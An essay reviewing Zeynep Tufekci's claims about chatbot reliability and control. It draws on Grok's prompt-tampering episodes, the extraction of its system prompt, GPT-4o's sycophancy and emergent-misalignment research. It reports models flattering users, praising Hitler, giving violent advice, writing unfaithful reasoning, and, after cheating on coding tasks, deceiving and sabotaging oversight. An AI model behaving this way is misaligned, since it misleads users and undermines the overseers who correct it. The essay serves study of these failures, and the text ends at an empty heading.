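# Zeynep Tufekci on what chatbot failures show about the reliability and control of AI

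## Who Tufekci is and how she describes language models

Zeynep Tufekci is a sociologist at Princeton University and an opinion writer for The New York Times. Since December 2022 she has written and lectured about chatbots such as ChatGPT and the large language models behind them, which are statistical models that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. She says such a model produces the answer that looks most likely without testing whether it is true, and she calls it a "plausibility engine". Much of her evidence comes from well-known chatbot failures, especially two in 2025 that involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Tufekci thinks the technology was working normally during these failures, which most people took for malfunctions.

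Tufekci comes from Turkey and began as a programmer at IBM, where she worked on Turkey's internet infrastructure, according to *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks*, a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. She then moved into social science. In 2012, when many commentators were celebrating what data could do for elections, she warned in The New York Times about political campaigns that target voters by algorithm, and people told her she was exaggerating. Her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) is about protest movements that organise online. According to Princeton University's profile, *Zeynep Tufekci*, she was a Pulitzer Prize finalist in 2022 for her commentary on the Covid-19 pandemic, directs a research lab on AI and society, and is writing a book on AI's social implications. She is not a machine-learning researcher, and her case about language models rests on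 news reports, other people's research and her own trials of the chatbots.

### The texts, 2022 to 2026

The earliest of these pieces, *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?* (Tufekci, 2022), appeared on 15 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, Tufekci recalled Plato's complaint that writing would give learners a show of wisdom without the reality. She had asked the chatbot about journalists who work with hacked material, cryptocurrency regulation and the state of American democracy, and found its answers cogent and clear. On harder topics she sometimes got "highly plausible answers that were flat-out wrong", and she saw that only a reader who already knew the subject would notice. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had already banned ChatGPT's answers for much the same reason.

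She argued that Plato was wrong about writing and that schools could make use of chatbots. Pupils could gather material with a chatbot at home, then check it and write the essay in class with their teachers. This would require more teachers, which could put poorer schools at a disadvantage. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT* (2022) includes the column's closing call for policies that let people live with dignity even if machines make their skills obsolete. She took the threat to livelihoods seriously at the time, but was later sceptical about mass job losses.

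Two columns on Grok followed in 2025. *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind* (Tufekci, 2025), published on 17 May, is about the chatbot's sudden habit of bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The second column, published on 11 July after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, contains the phrase "plausibility engines". The Daily Herald reprinted it as *Tufekci: 'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*.

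On 2 December 2025, Tufekci gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading academic conference on AI. Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) reports an audience of nearly 10,000. She gave a lecture with almost the same title in Britain on 4 June 2026, and Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) describes that event in some detail.

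On 30 June 2026, the New York Times published Tufekci's essay "The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact". In it, she extended her argument from what chatbots say to what jobs they can do. The Oman Observer ran a somewhat shortened version as *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026), and Simanaitis (2026), in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I*, quotes passages that the shortened version lacks.

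### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred rounds.

The probabilities come from training. Developers start with a network whose numerical settings, often many billions of them, are random. They run it over existing text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token, so the penalty is large when the model gave that token a very low probability. The training program then shifts every setting slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. At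 this stage, predictions are judged only against the text, so if a web page names the wrong capital of Australia, the model is penalized more for giving the correct city a higher probability than the wrong one.

As an invented example, suppose a model assigns probabilities to the words that could follow "The capital of Australia is", giving Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and all other words together 0.05. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, so about one answer in four will name Sydney. If ten people ask separately, the chance that at least one of them gets Sydney is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. The false sentence is as grammatical as the true one and is worded as confidently, and the reader is not shown the probabilities. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

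Developers can make the choice less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which cuts Sydney's probability to about 11 per cent. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, which here is Canberra. If the training text had made Sydney more likely, the same setting would produce Sydney every time. Current chatbots almost always get this question right, but they are less reliable on questions where the training text is thin, contradictory or wrong.

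After this training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning repeats the process on a smaller set of examples, such as well-written answers to users' questions. Training from human feedback uses people's ratings of the model's outputs instead. Tufekci describes large teams who give the outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which is roughly right, though people rate only a sample. Usually, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. People tend to like agreement, and Tufekci blames this stage for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

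The system prompt comes later, when the chatbot is in use. It is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the operator places before the user's message. The user usually does not see it. In the June 2026 essay, Tufekci gives an example from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which is instructed not to curse unless the user asks for it or curses a lot, and even then only sparingly. A programmer who wanted this behaviour from conventional software would have to specify how many curses count as "a lot". The model has no such threshold. The instruction is more text for it to continue, and it works by shifting the probabilities of what comes next. In the invented example, if a system prompt about common geography mistakes raised the probability of Canberra to 0.90 and cut that of Sydney to 0.06, the chatbot would be much more accurate, but about one answer in seventeen would still be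 Sydney.

Conventional software answers the same question by looking it up. A programmer stores a table of countries and capitals, and the program returns the same entry for Australia on every run. If the entry is missing, the program reports an error, and if it is wrong, someone can find the line and correct it. A language model has no such line, because what it has absorbed about Australia is spread across its settings along with everything else. Tufekci describes this as the difference between symbolic systems, which follow rules that people wrote, and connectionist ones, which draw their answers from patterns in data. She says most science fiction and most public debate prepared people for the symbolic kind.

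The two "nudges" Tufekci names in the essay are human feedback and system prompts. She leaves out that developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, where the reward does depend on a correct result. This omission matters more for some parts of her argument than for others.

### Her three claims

One claim is that a model's explanations of its own behavior are unreliable. If a model writes whatever looks most likely, it produces statements about itself by the same process as statements about any other subject. A chatbot asked to explain an answer will give a plausible reason, but that reason may not match the computation that produced the answer. This became a practical problem in May 2025, when Tufekci shared an exchange in which Grok produced what purported to be its own system prompt, word for word, as Futurism's *Smoking Gun?*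 reported. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether Grok copied the prompt or made it up.

In July 2025 Tufekci wrote that language models "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed". A year later she made a weaker claim, that we cannot *fully* control them and that developers can never be sure a nudge will work as intended, because they do not entirely understand how the models work. The later claim is much easier to defend because it holds as long as some failures remain, while a developer who could set some behaviour precisely and predictably would refute the earlier one. She counts among those failures jailbreaks, which are messages users send to get a model to act against its safeguards.

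Tufekci is bolder about reliability. In the June 2026 essay, she writes that language models do not test whether their output is correct and that "they'll never be able to on their own". She thinks cleaner data would not help, because a model trained only on peer-reviewed science would still produce what is plausible. She makes an exception for work that an automatic test can mark right or wrong, such as much of programming. The words "on their own" also allow for a harness, which is conventional software around a model that limits its actions and checks its output. Tufekci speaks of "digital cages". She concludes that models cannot do the great majority of human jobs without an occasional disaster, and that no upgrade will change this. The claim about upgrades is a forecast, and past failures are only limited evidence for it.

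All three claims start from the description of language models as plausibility engines, but one can be true of a model without the others. A model that followed every instruction could still get its facts wrong, and one that was very accurate about facts could still misdescribe how it works.

### Good enough to disrupt

Tufekci thinks AI can be unreliable and still do harm. In the abstract for her December 2025 NeurIPS keynote, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she observes that pessimists and optimists about AI are both fixated on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or of a superintelligence that far exceeds them. Both therefore treat today's models as a less intelligent human who is slowly getting smarter. She compares this to calling the car a horseless carriage. In the Fulbright lecture, she recalled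 that early commentators compared the car's speed with a horse's and looked forward to streets without manure, but missed the traffic jams, the polluted air and the changed climate. She said there that the industry is selling a "human on a chip" while people are actually getting "a useful toaster".

She worries instead about "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", a phrase she had already used in a lecture at MIT in February 2025. The Tech quotes her as saying that cars beat horses because they were so much easier to come by, and that speed had little to do with it. She argues that many social arrangements depend on certain things being hard to do. A tailored cover letter used to show that an applicant cared about the job, because writing one took an evening. Now an applicant can generate hundreds, the employer can screen them by machine, and nobody learns anything from the letter. School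 essays also lose their value as proof of effort. Courts face filings that cite invented cases, and researchers face a glut of papers. A model can cause all of this without being better than a person, or even usually right.

Her historical parallel is the printing press. The Catholic Church welcomed it as a faster way to print indulgences, but it went on to spread the Reformation. She adds in the abstract that the religious wars that followed killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined. The parallel does not depend on this claim, and the abstract gives no source for it. The claim is very hard to believe for the world as a whole, because the Second World War alone killed around 3 per cent of humanity, a larger share than the usual estimates for the wars of religion.

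This thesis is in some tension with her view of jobs. In *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, Ingram quotes at length from a synopsis of the keynote written by Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University. In Hullman's account, disruption comes once a system is useful enough for institutions to build it into their routines, even if its performance is uneven. But an employer can adopt such a system for customer service as easily as for cover letters. The two positions are consistent only if Tufekci means that models cannot do jobs *safely*, not that employers will refrain from using them.

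Tufekci has emphasized different remedies over time, or at least to different audiences. At MIT, she said it was naive to think that anyone could keep such a tool to themselves, and she wanted people to focus on managing the transition. By June 2026, according to Fulbright UK, she was urging governments to mandate guardrails and comparing the companies' output to pollution that nobody makes them clean up. She also warned about one likely response, requiring people to prove they are human with an iris scan, because a handful of technology firms would end up holding the biometric records of billions.

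At NeurIPS, a man in the audience told Tufekci he and others in the field already knew about these worries over trust and truth. She answered that she mostly heard people in AI talk about mass unemployment and human extinction. Alex Reisner, who covered the talk for The Atlantic and whom Ingram cites, thought both might be right, because many developers do work on the tangible problems while the public conversation, including what the most prominent developers say, is mostly about imagined ones.

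## The "white genocide" episode and what a chatbot can say about itself

On Tuesday 13 May 2025, someone posted a video on X of a procession of crosses, with a caption claiming that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer in South Africa. Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa, shared it, and a user asked Grok about the claim. According to Tufekci's column, Grok's reply largely debunked it, citing statistics that showed a big fall in attacks on farmers and linking the procession to crime in general.

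The next day, Grok began bringing up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* repeats examples collected by Wired, in which questions about the renaming of HBO Max, cuts to Medicaid and a baseball player's salary all drew passages on "white genocide". This went on for several hours, and someone later deleted many of the replies. Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* reproduces Grok's answer to a user who had asked, roughly, whether we are all doomed. The answer describes the genocide as something "I'm instructed to accept as real based on provided facts", then claims to be sceptical of any narrative.

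The alleged system prompt that Tufekci got Grok to recite included instructions to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". It also included instructions to acknowledge that the issue was complex, to doubt mainstream accounts that dismissed the claim, and not to condone violence.

### A badly written instruction or an invented one

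Tufekci's first hypothesis was that the text was real but badly drafted. It begins "When responding to queries" without specifying which queries. Someone who wanted Grok to take a certain line on South Africa whenever the subject came up should have written "queries about South Africa". Without that limit, the instruction also applies to questions about baseball salaries, which would explain why Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated replies. But the hypothesis doesn't fit well with the later words "even if the query is unrelated". Either whoever wrote it did want the subject raised everywhere, which would be strange, or Grok made up at least that phrase to fit the behaviour Tufekci was asking about.

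Her other hypothesis was that Grok had made up the whole text. If a user asks a language model why it keeps raising a subject, an instruction to raise that subject is a very plausible answer. Defector goes further and argues that any match with the real prompt would be entirely accidental. That seems too strong, because language models are good at copying text they have been given, including a system prompt. Grok could have recited its prompt correctly without any insight into its own workings.

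Asking again in several fresh conversations would have helped to tell a copy from an invention, because a copy should come out nearly the same each time, while an invention would probably vary. This test became less useful once Tufekci posted her screenshot, since Grok could search X and might have found the text there. Two months later, the software developer Simon Willison described a similar problem in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. A user seemed to have extracted the prompt of xAI's most expensive model, but Willison could not rule out that the model had found the ordinary version's prompt on the web.

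### What the column infers

Tufekci drew a different lesson from each hypothesis. If the prompt was real, one engineer at one company could change what millions of people believe, which she called terrifying. If Grok invented it, chatbots can deceive people convincingly. She also thought the episode showed how weak the company's control was, since Grok had not simply done what its owner might want.

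The first two lessons depend on whether the prompt was real or invented, and each possibility is alarming in its own way. At least one of the lessons therefore holds, but we can't tell which. A convincing-looking prompt is about as likely to appear on the screen in either case, so the screenshot is poor evidence for concentrated power. It is good evidence that even an experienced observer cannot tell from a chatbot's output why the chatbot is misbehaving, which is enough to support Tufekci's claim about self-explanation. Both possibilities can also be partly true, if someone changed the prompt and Grok then recited it inaccurately.

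The episode supports Tufekci's point about weak control if the instruction was only about South Africa, because Grok then applied it far too widely. If the instruction also covered unrelated questions, Grok did as instructed, and the fault lay with whoever wrote the instruction. Platformer drew the opposite conclusion from Tufekci's and took the same replies as a sign that chatbots ultimately express what their creators tell them to. It quoted the writer Max Read, who thought that an AI "we know how to control" deserves the same suspicion as any newspaper or cable channel.

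### What xAI said and published

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday 15 May, it announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 the previous morning, Pacific time. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. That wording fits a narrow instruction slightly better than a sweeping one, but it is compatible with both. xAI did not name the person. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that the company also did not explain how someone without authorisation could have had such access.

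The statement is much better evidence for concentrated power than anything Grok produced, because xAI was admitting something that embarrassed it. There was also a precedent in February 2025, when users discovered a new line in the system prompt instructing Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and, according to Platformer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a since-deleted post that the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

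By xAI's own account, someone rewrote a public chatbot's political instructions without approval twice in three months. The word "unauthorized" is open to doubt, and several commentators suspected Musk, but the argument about power holds whether or not he was responsible. If he ordered the change, one man can slant the answers that millions of people read, and if he did not, an employee can. Marcus was unsure how seriously to take the recited prompt, but he reached much the same view without relying on it in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?* He expected powerful people to use language models to shape opinion sooner or later. In July 2025, Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* argued that whoever controls a centralised AI system will almost inevitably adjust it to suit their own interests, and that users should be able to choose their own values,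 sources and filters.

xAI promised to add checks on employees' changes, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The public would be able to comment "on every prompt change that we make to Grok", as Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok's “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification* quotes the company.

xAI kept the last promise for a while, though imperfectly. It published the prompts within days, and in July outsiders could follow some of the edits made around Grok's antisemitic outburst. But when xAI explained that outburst, it blamed a sentence that Willison could not find in the published history. He concluded that updating the files by hand was not good enough. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. But the Future of Life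 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gathered evidence until 3 June, counted xAI as one of two companies out of nine that published prompts, and dated its last update to December 2025. Either xAI left Grok's prompts unchanged for about five months or it stopped reporting the changes. The second is much more likely, given how often AI companies adjust their prompts.

xAI does not appear to have ever confirmed the text that Tufekci obtained. heise looked at the prompts the company released after the episode and found mostly technical instructions, with no trace of political influence. That is what one would expect if xAI had already removed the offending lines, so it does not count against her text. The company could settle the matter by publishing the prompt as it stood on the morning of 14 May. People often say that nobody understands why language models do what they do, but the main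 thing the public does not know about this episode is the wording of a piece of ordinary English that xAI presumably still has.

### Can a model observe itself?

Tufekci's claim about self-explanation covers more than recited prompts, and researchers have tested it directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first released by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey altered Claude models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To isolate the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently said yes, reported the injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

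Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions. The model did not say yes more often, so the patterns were not simply pushing it towards agreement.

Given these numbers, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection and the model says yes in 20 per cent of those. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Even at that rate, a yes would be right 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or about 87 per cent, of the time. After a no, the chance of an injection would still be about 45 per cent, down from 50. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm", and that the models often added details about their experience that he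 could not verify and that may be invented.

In another experiment, closer to Grok's situation, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally described the word as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model described the word as intended. This suggests that it was using some internal trace of its earlier state, which is more than Tufekci's account would predict. It also means that tampering with the trace can change the explanation.

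Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubted that such results show a model monitoring itself, since it might only be registering that something is unusual. They therefore added a condition in which they left the activations untouched and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it, much as Grok's prompt supposedly did. They could not use Anthropic's models, so they tested two openly available ones, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. Both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also frequently reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been manipulated. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation at all. They conclude that these tests fail to demonstrate introspection, not that models lack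 it.

A model's answer can also leave out information present in its internal activations. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not the researchers had injected a concept. But they found signs of the injection in the model's intermediate layers using a logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. Rewording the prompt raised the model's accuracy to as much as 84 per cent. This is encouraging for people who hope to build models that report on themselves, but it is little help to someone questioning a chatbot on X, who has no way of knowing which wording works.

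### Stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, which it may not. One way to test this is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the answer probably depended little on the written steps.

Another is to slip a hint into the question and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers tried this on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent, a difference that a single faithfulness score would hide.

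Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also arises without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found that models sometimes gave the same answer to two questions that required opposite answers, such as "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. Tufekci is right that a stated reason can be a plausible story, but these results suggest that such reasons are unreliable rather than worthless.

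### Looking inside instead of asking

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations directly, so they do not have to rely on its own account of how it reached an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from 2025 in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature associated with Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". To test whether this feature affected the answer, they suppressed it and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had only asked the model how it reached "Austin", it could have said that it first identified Texas and then recalled the capital, whether or not it had done so.

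The method is slow because each prompt takes a lot of human work. It also relies on a second, more readable model that imitates the original but may work differently inside. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a quicker method, natural language autoencoders. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original one.

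These descriptions have helped researchers find things that a model could hardly have told them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian, and the descriptions led researchers to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses. In another case, the model ignored a tool's rigged output and repeated an answer it had worked out earlier. The descriptions revealed this, and a separate analysis of the model's internal features confirmed it.

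The descriptions come from a language model too. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they include verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these rarer. Šekrst and Geld explain that such errors can survive training because a sentence can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Anthropic itself looks for themes across many descriptions and checks them by other methods before fully trusting them. In principle, xAI could have used such methods in May 2025 to find out which words in the prompt made Grok answer a question about baseball by talking about South Africa. Tufekci could not, because they require access to the model's activations and she had only the chat window.

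## How far developers can steer a model

Tufekci thinks developers have little control over what a model does, even when they can study its activations. In the July 2025 column, *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, she writes that language models "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed." There and in the June 2026 essay, she goes through the ways a company can shape a chatbot and explains how each goes wrong. The failures she describes are real, but how well they support her view depends on what caused each one. In most cases, the company later published an explanation.

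### Training data

Tufekci's oldest example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. "LLMs are what they eat", she writes. A model trained on the worst of the internet can reproduce it, and companies collect as much data as they can because more data seems to make models better. *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale*, in The Irish Times, says that the data sets are so large that removing all the toxic material would be very laborious.

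Tay is a poor example of Tufekci's point. Microsoft built it before today's kind of large language model existed, and blamed its behaviour on messages from a group of users who set out to provoke it after its release. Research on fine-tuning provided better evidence in 2026.

### The July 2025 Grok episode

X users had long complained that Grok was too "woke". Tufekci says they objected to factual answers on subjects such as vaccines and the 2020 election. Musk asked his followers for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning facts that were politically incorrect but true. Many sent conspiracy theories, including some about Jews. In early July he announced an improved Grok and told users they should notice a difference. Around then, xAI also added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them.

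On Tuesday 8 July, a fake account under the name Cindy Steinberg, designed to stir outrage, cheered the Texas floods because the victims were white children. Trying to identify who was behind it, Grok wrote that people who spread "anti-white hate" often had Jewish surnames like Steinberg. Asked who could best deal with this, it named Adolf Hitler. It then called itself MechaHitler, after a robotic Hitler in a 1990s video game. Some of its replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

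xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, and Musk said the next day that the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts". Turkey banned Grok for insulting President Erdoğan and his late mother, and the Polish government pressed the European Commission to investigate. xAI launched a new version, Grok 4, in the same week. A user asked it to name, in one word, the group primarily responsible for mass migration to the West, and it answered "Jews".

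Tufekci blamed the training data together with the "politically incorrect" line. Her column came out on Friday 11 July, and xAI published its explanation late that night. It said that an update on the evening of 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, xAI's staff traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok matched the hateful posts already in a thread when it should have refused.

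Tufekci probably picked the wrong sentence, although one of xAI's three sentences has much the same meaning, and xAI also removed hers. She missed the instruction to mirror other users, which explains more of what happened. That instruction also makes Tay a closer parallel than she realised, since both chatbots picked up hatred from the people talking to them.

xAI's account doesn't mention training data, but that does not clear it. To produce a slur about surnames, Grok must have met it somewhere, either in training or in the X posts it can read. Grok 4's answer about migration came after xAI had disabled the old instructions, which hints at some other source, but a single reply to a leading question is thin evidence. xAI also had an interest in presenting the episode as an accident with old code.

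Tufekci's general point about nudging holds up better than her diagnosis. xAI says its staff had written instructions about tone and engagement, and had to run experiments to find out which of them had led Grok to praise Hitler. But Grok followed its instruction to match the thread at the expense of its other instructions, so it did not exactly disobey. In the June 2026 essay, as the Oman Observer printed it, Tufekci adds that system prompts become a more distant memory as a chat gets longer. That may have happened here too, since a long hateful thread contains much more text than a few lines of instructions.

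James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, gave The Irish Times a more ordinary explanation, that "Grok was badly tuned". He recommended regression testing, in which a company repeats the same tests after every change to catch unexpected effects. A former xAI employee said staff were trying to force Grok towards a particular view without enough safety testing. If they are right, the episode is evidence about xAI at least as much as about language models. xAI would very likely have caught the problem before the public did if it had tested Grok on a few antisemitic threads.

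### Gemini's images

Tufekci says the problem extends beyond Grok. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis, female popes and an Asian "founding father of America". She says Google had clearly instructed it not to favour white men too much. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players, but had failed to account for requests where a range was obviously wrong. He did not say whether Google did this tuning through training or hidden instructions.

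Forgetting an exception is a human error that programmers often make in conventional software. Raghavan also described a second fault, which Tufekci leaves out although it supports her argument better. Over time, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. He promised improvements but could not guarantee that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results. That amounts to conceding the weaker claim Tufekci made in 2026, that developers cannot *fully* control their models.

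### Human feedback

Tufekci argues that human feedback gradually turns models into "pliant sycophants and people pleasers". The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

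OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Training favours the honest answer as long as *w* is below one third. If *w* starts at 0.2, a change that adds 0.1 leaves the honest answer ahead. A developer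 who tested two such changes separately would find nothing wrong, even though together they bring *w* to 0.4, where training favours the flattering answer.

OpenAI's tests before the release went well, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it, but the company had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

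The case supports Tufekci's claim that developers steer models imprecisely, but not her claim that such failures are inevitable. Other reward signals had limited flattery before the update, and OpenAI could go back to the earlier model because that model had behaved better.

### Emergent misalignment

Tufekci also mentions researchers who gave OpenAI's chatbot "only a bit of fine-tuning on an unrelated aspect", after which it praised Hitler and vowed to enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues reported this experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and published it in Nature in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not warn the user about it.

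Nature Asia's press summary *整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026) reports the results. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as it had been trained to do. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. These answers included harmful or violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

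As a control, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. Another copy, trained on the same insecure code but with requests that said it was for a computer security class, showed no notable misalignment. Insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect. Giving it to someone who had not asked for it seems to have mattered. This makes "unrelated" a little misleading, because hiding a flaw from a user is already a small betrayal. Tufekci also leaves out that about four in five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned.

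*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a later OpenAI study of the cause, found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code, while training on correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery or a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

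Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and tested whether adding each one to the original model's activations caused misalignment. The most effective was a feature they called the "toxic persona", which caused misalignment when added to the original GPT-4o and suppressed it when subtracted from the fine-tuned versions. The bad training seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned from its original data.

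Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced such characters back to text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They found similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for passages that matched them. The search repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports "LLMs are what they eat" much better than Tay does. It also makes the problem harder to solve by cleaning data, since few people would remove every story with a villain from a model's training data.

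The remedies are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on 200 harmless examples. They could also sometimes use the toxic persona feature to detect misalignment before their ordinary tests did. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work by other researchers, who add a penalty during fine-tuning if the model's probabilities drift too far from the original model's, so that training on a narrow task is less likely to change behaviour elsewhere. But as the paper's title indicates, adjusting a model's activations directly can also cause misalignment.

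The effect is also partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before the fine-tuning to predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards. They were less successful at preventing the effect, since changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

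In early 2025, emergent misalignment was an excellent example of Tufekci's point that a nudge can have effects nobody foresaw. Researchers have since found much of the mechanism and an easy fix, which weakens her later remark that these models are "black boxes". But developers have to know something is wrong before they can apply the fix, and the effect also takes subtler forms in realistic conditions. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

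### Why one employee can do so much

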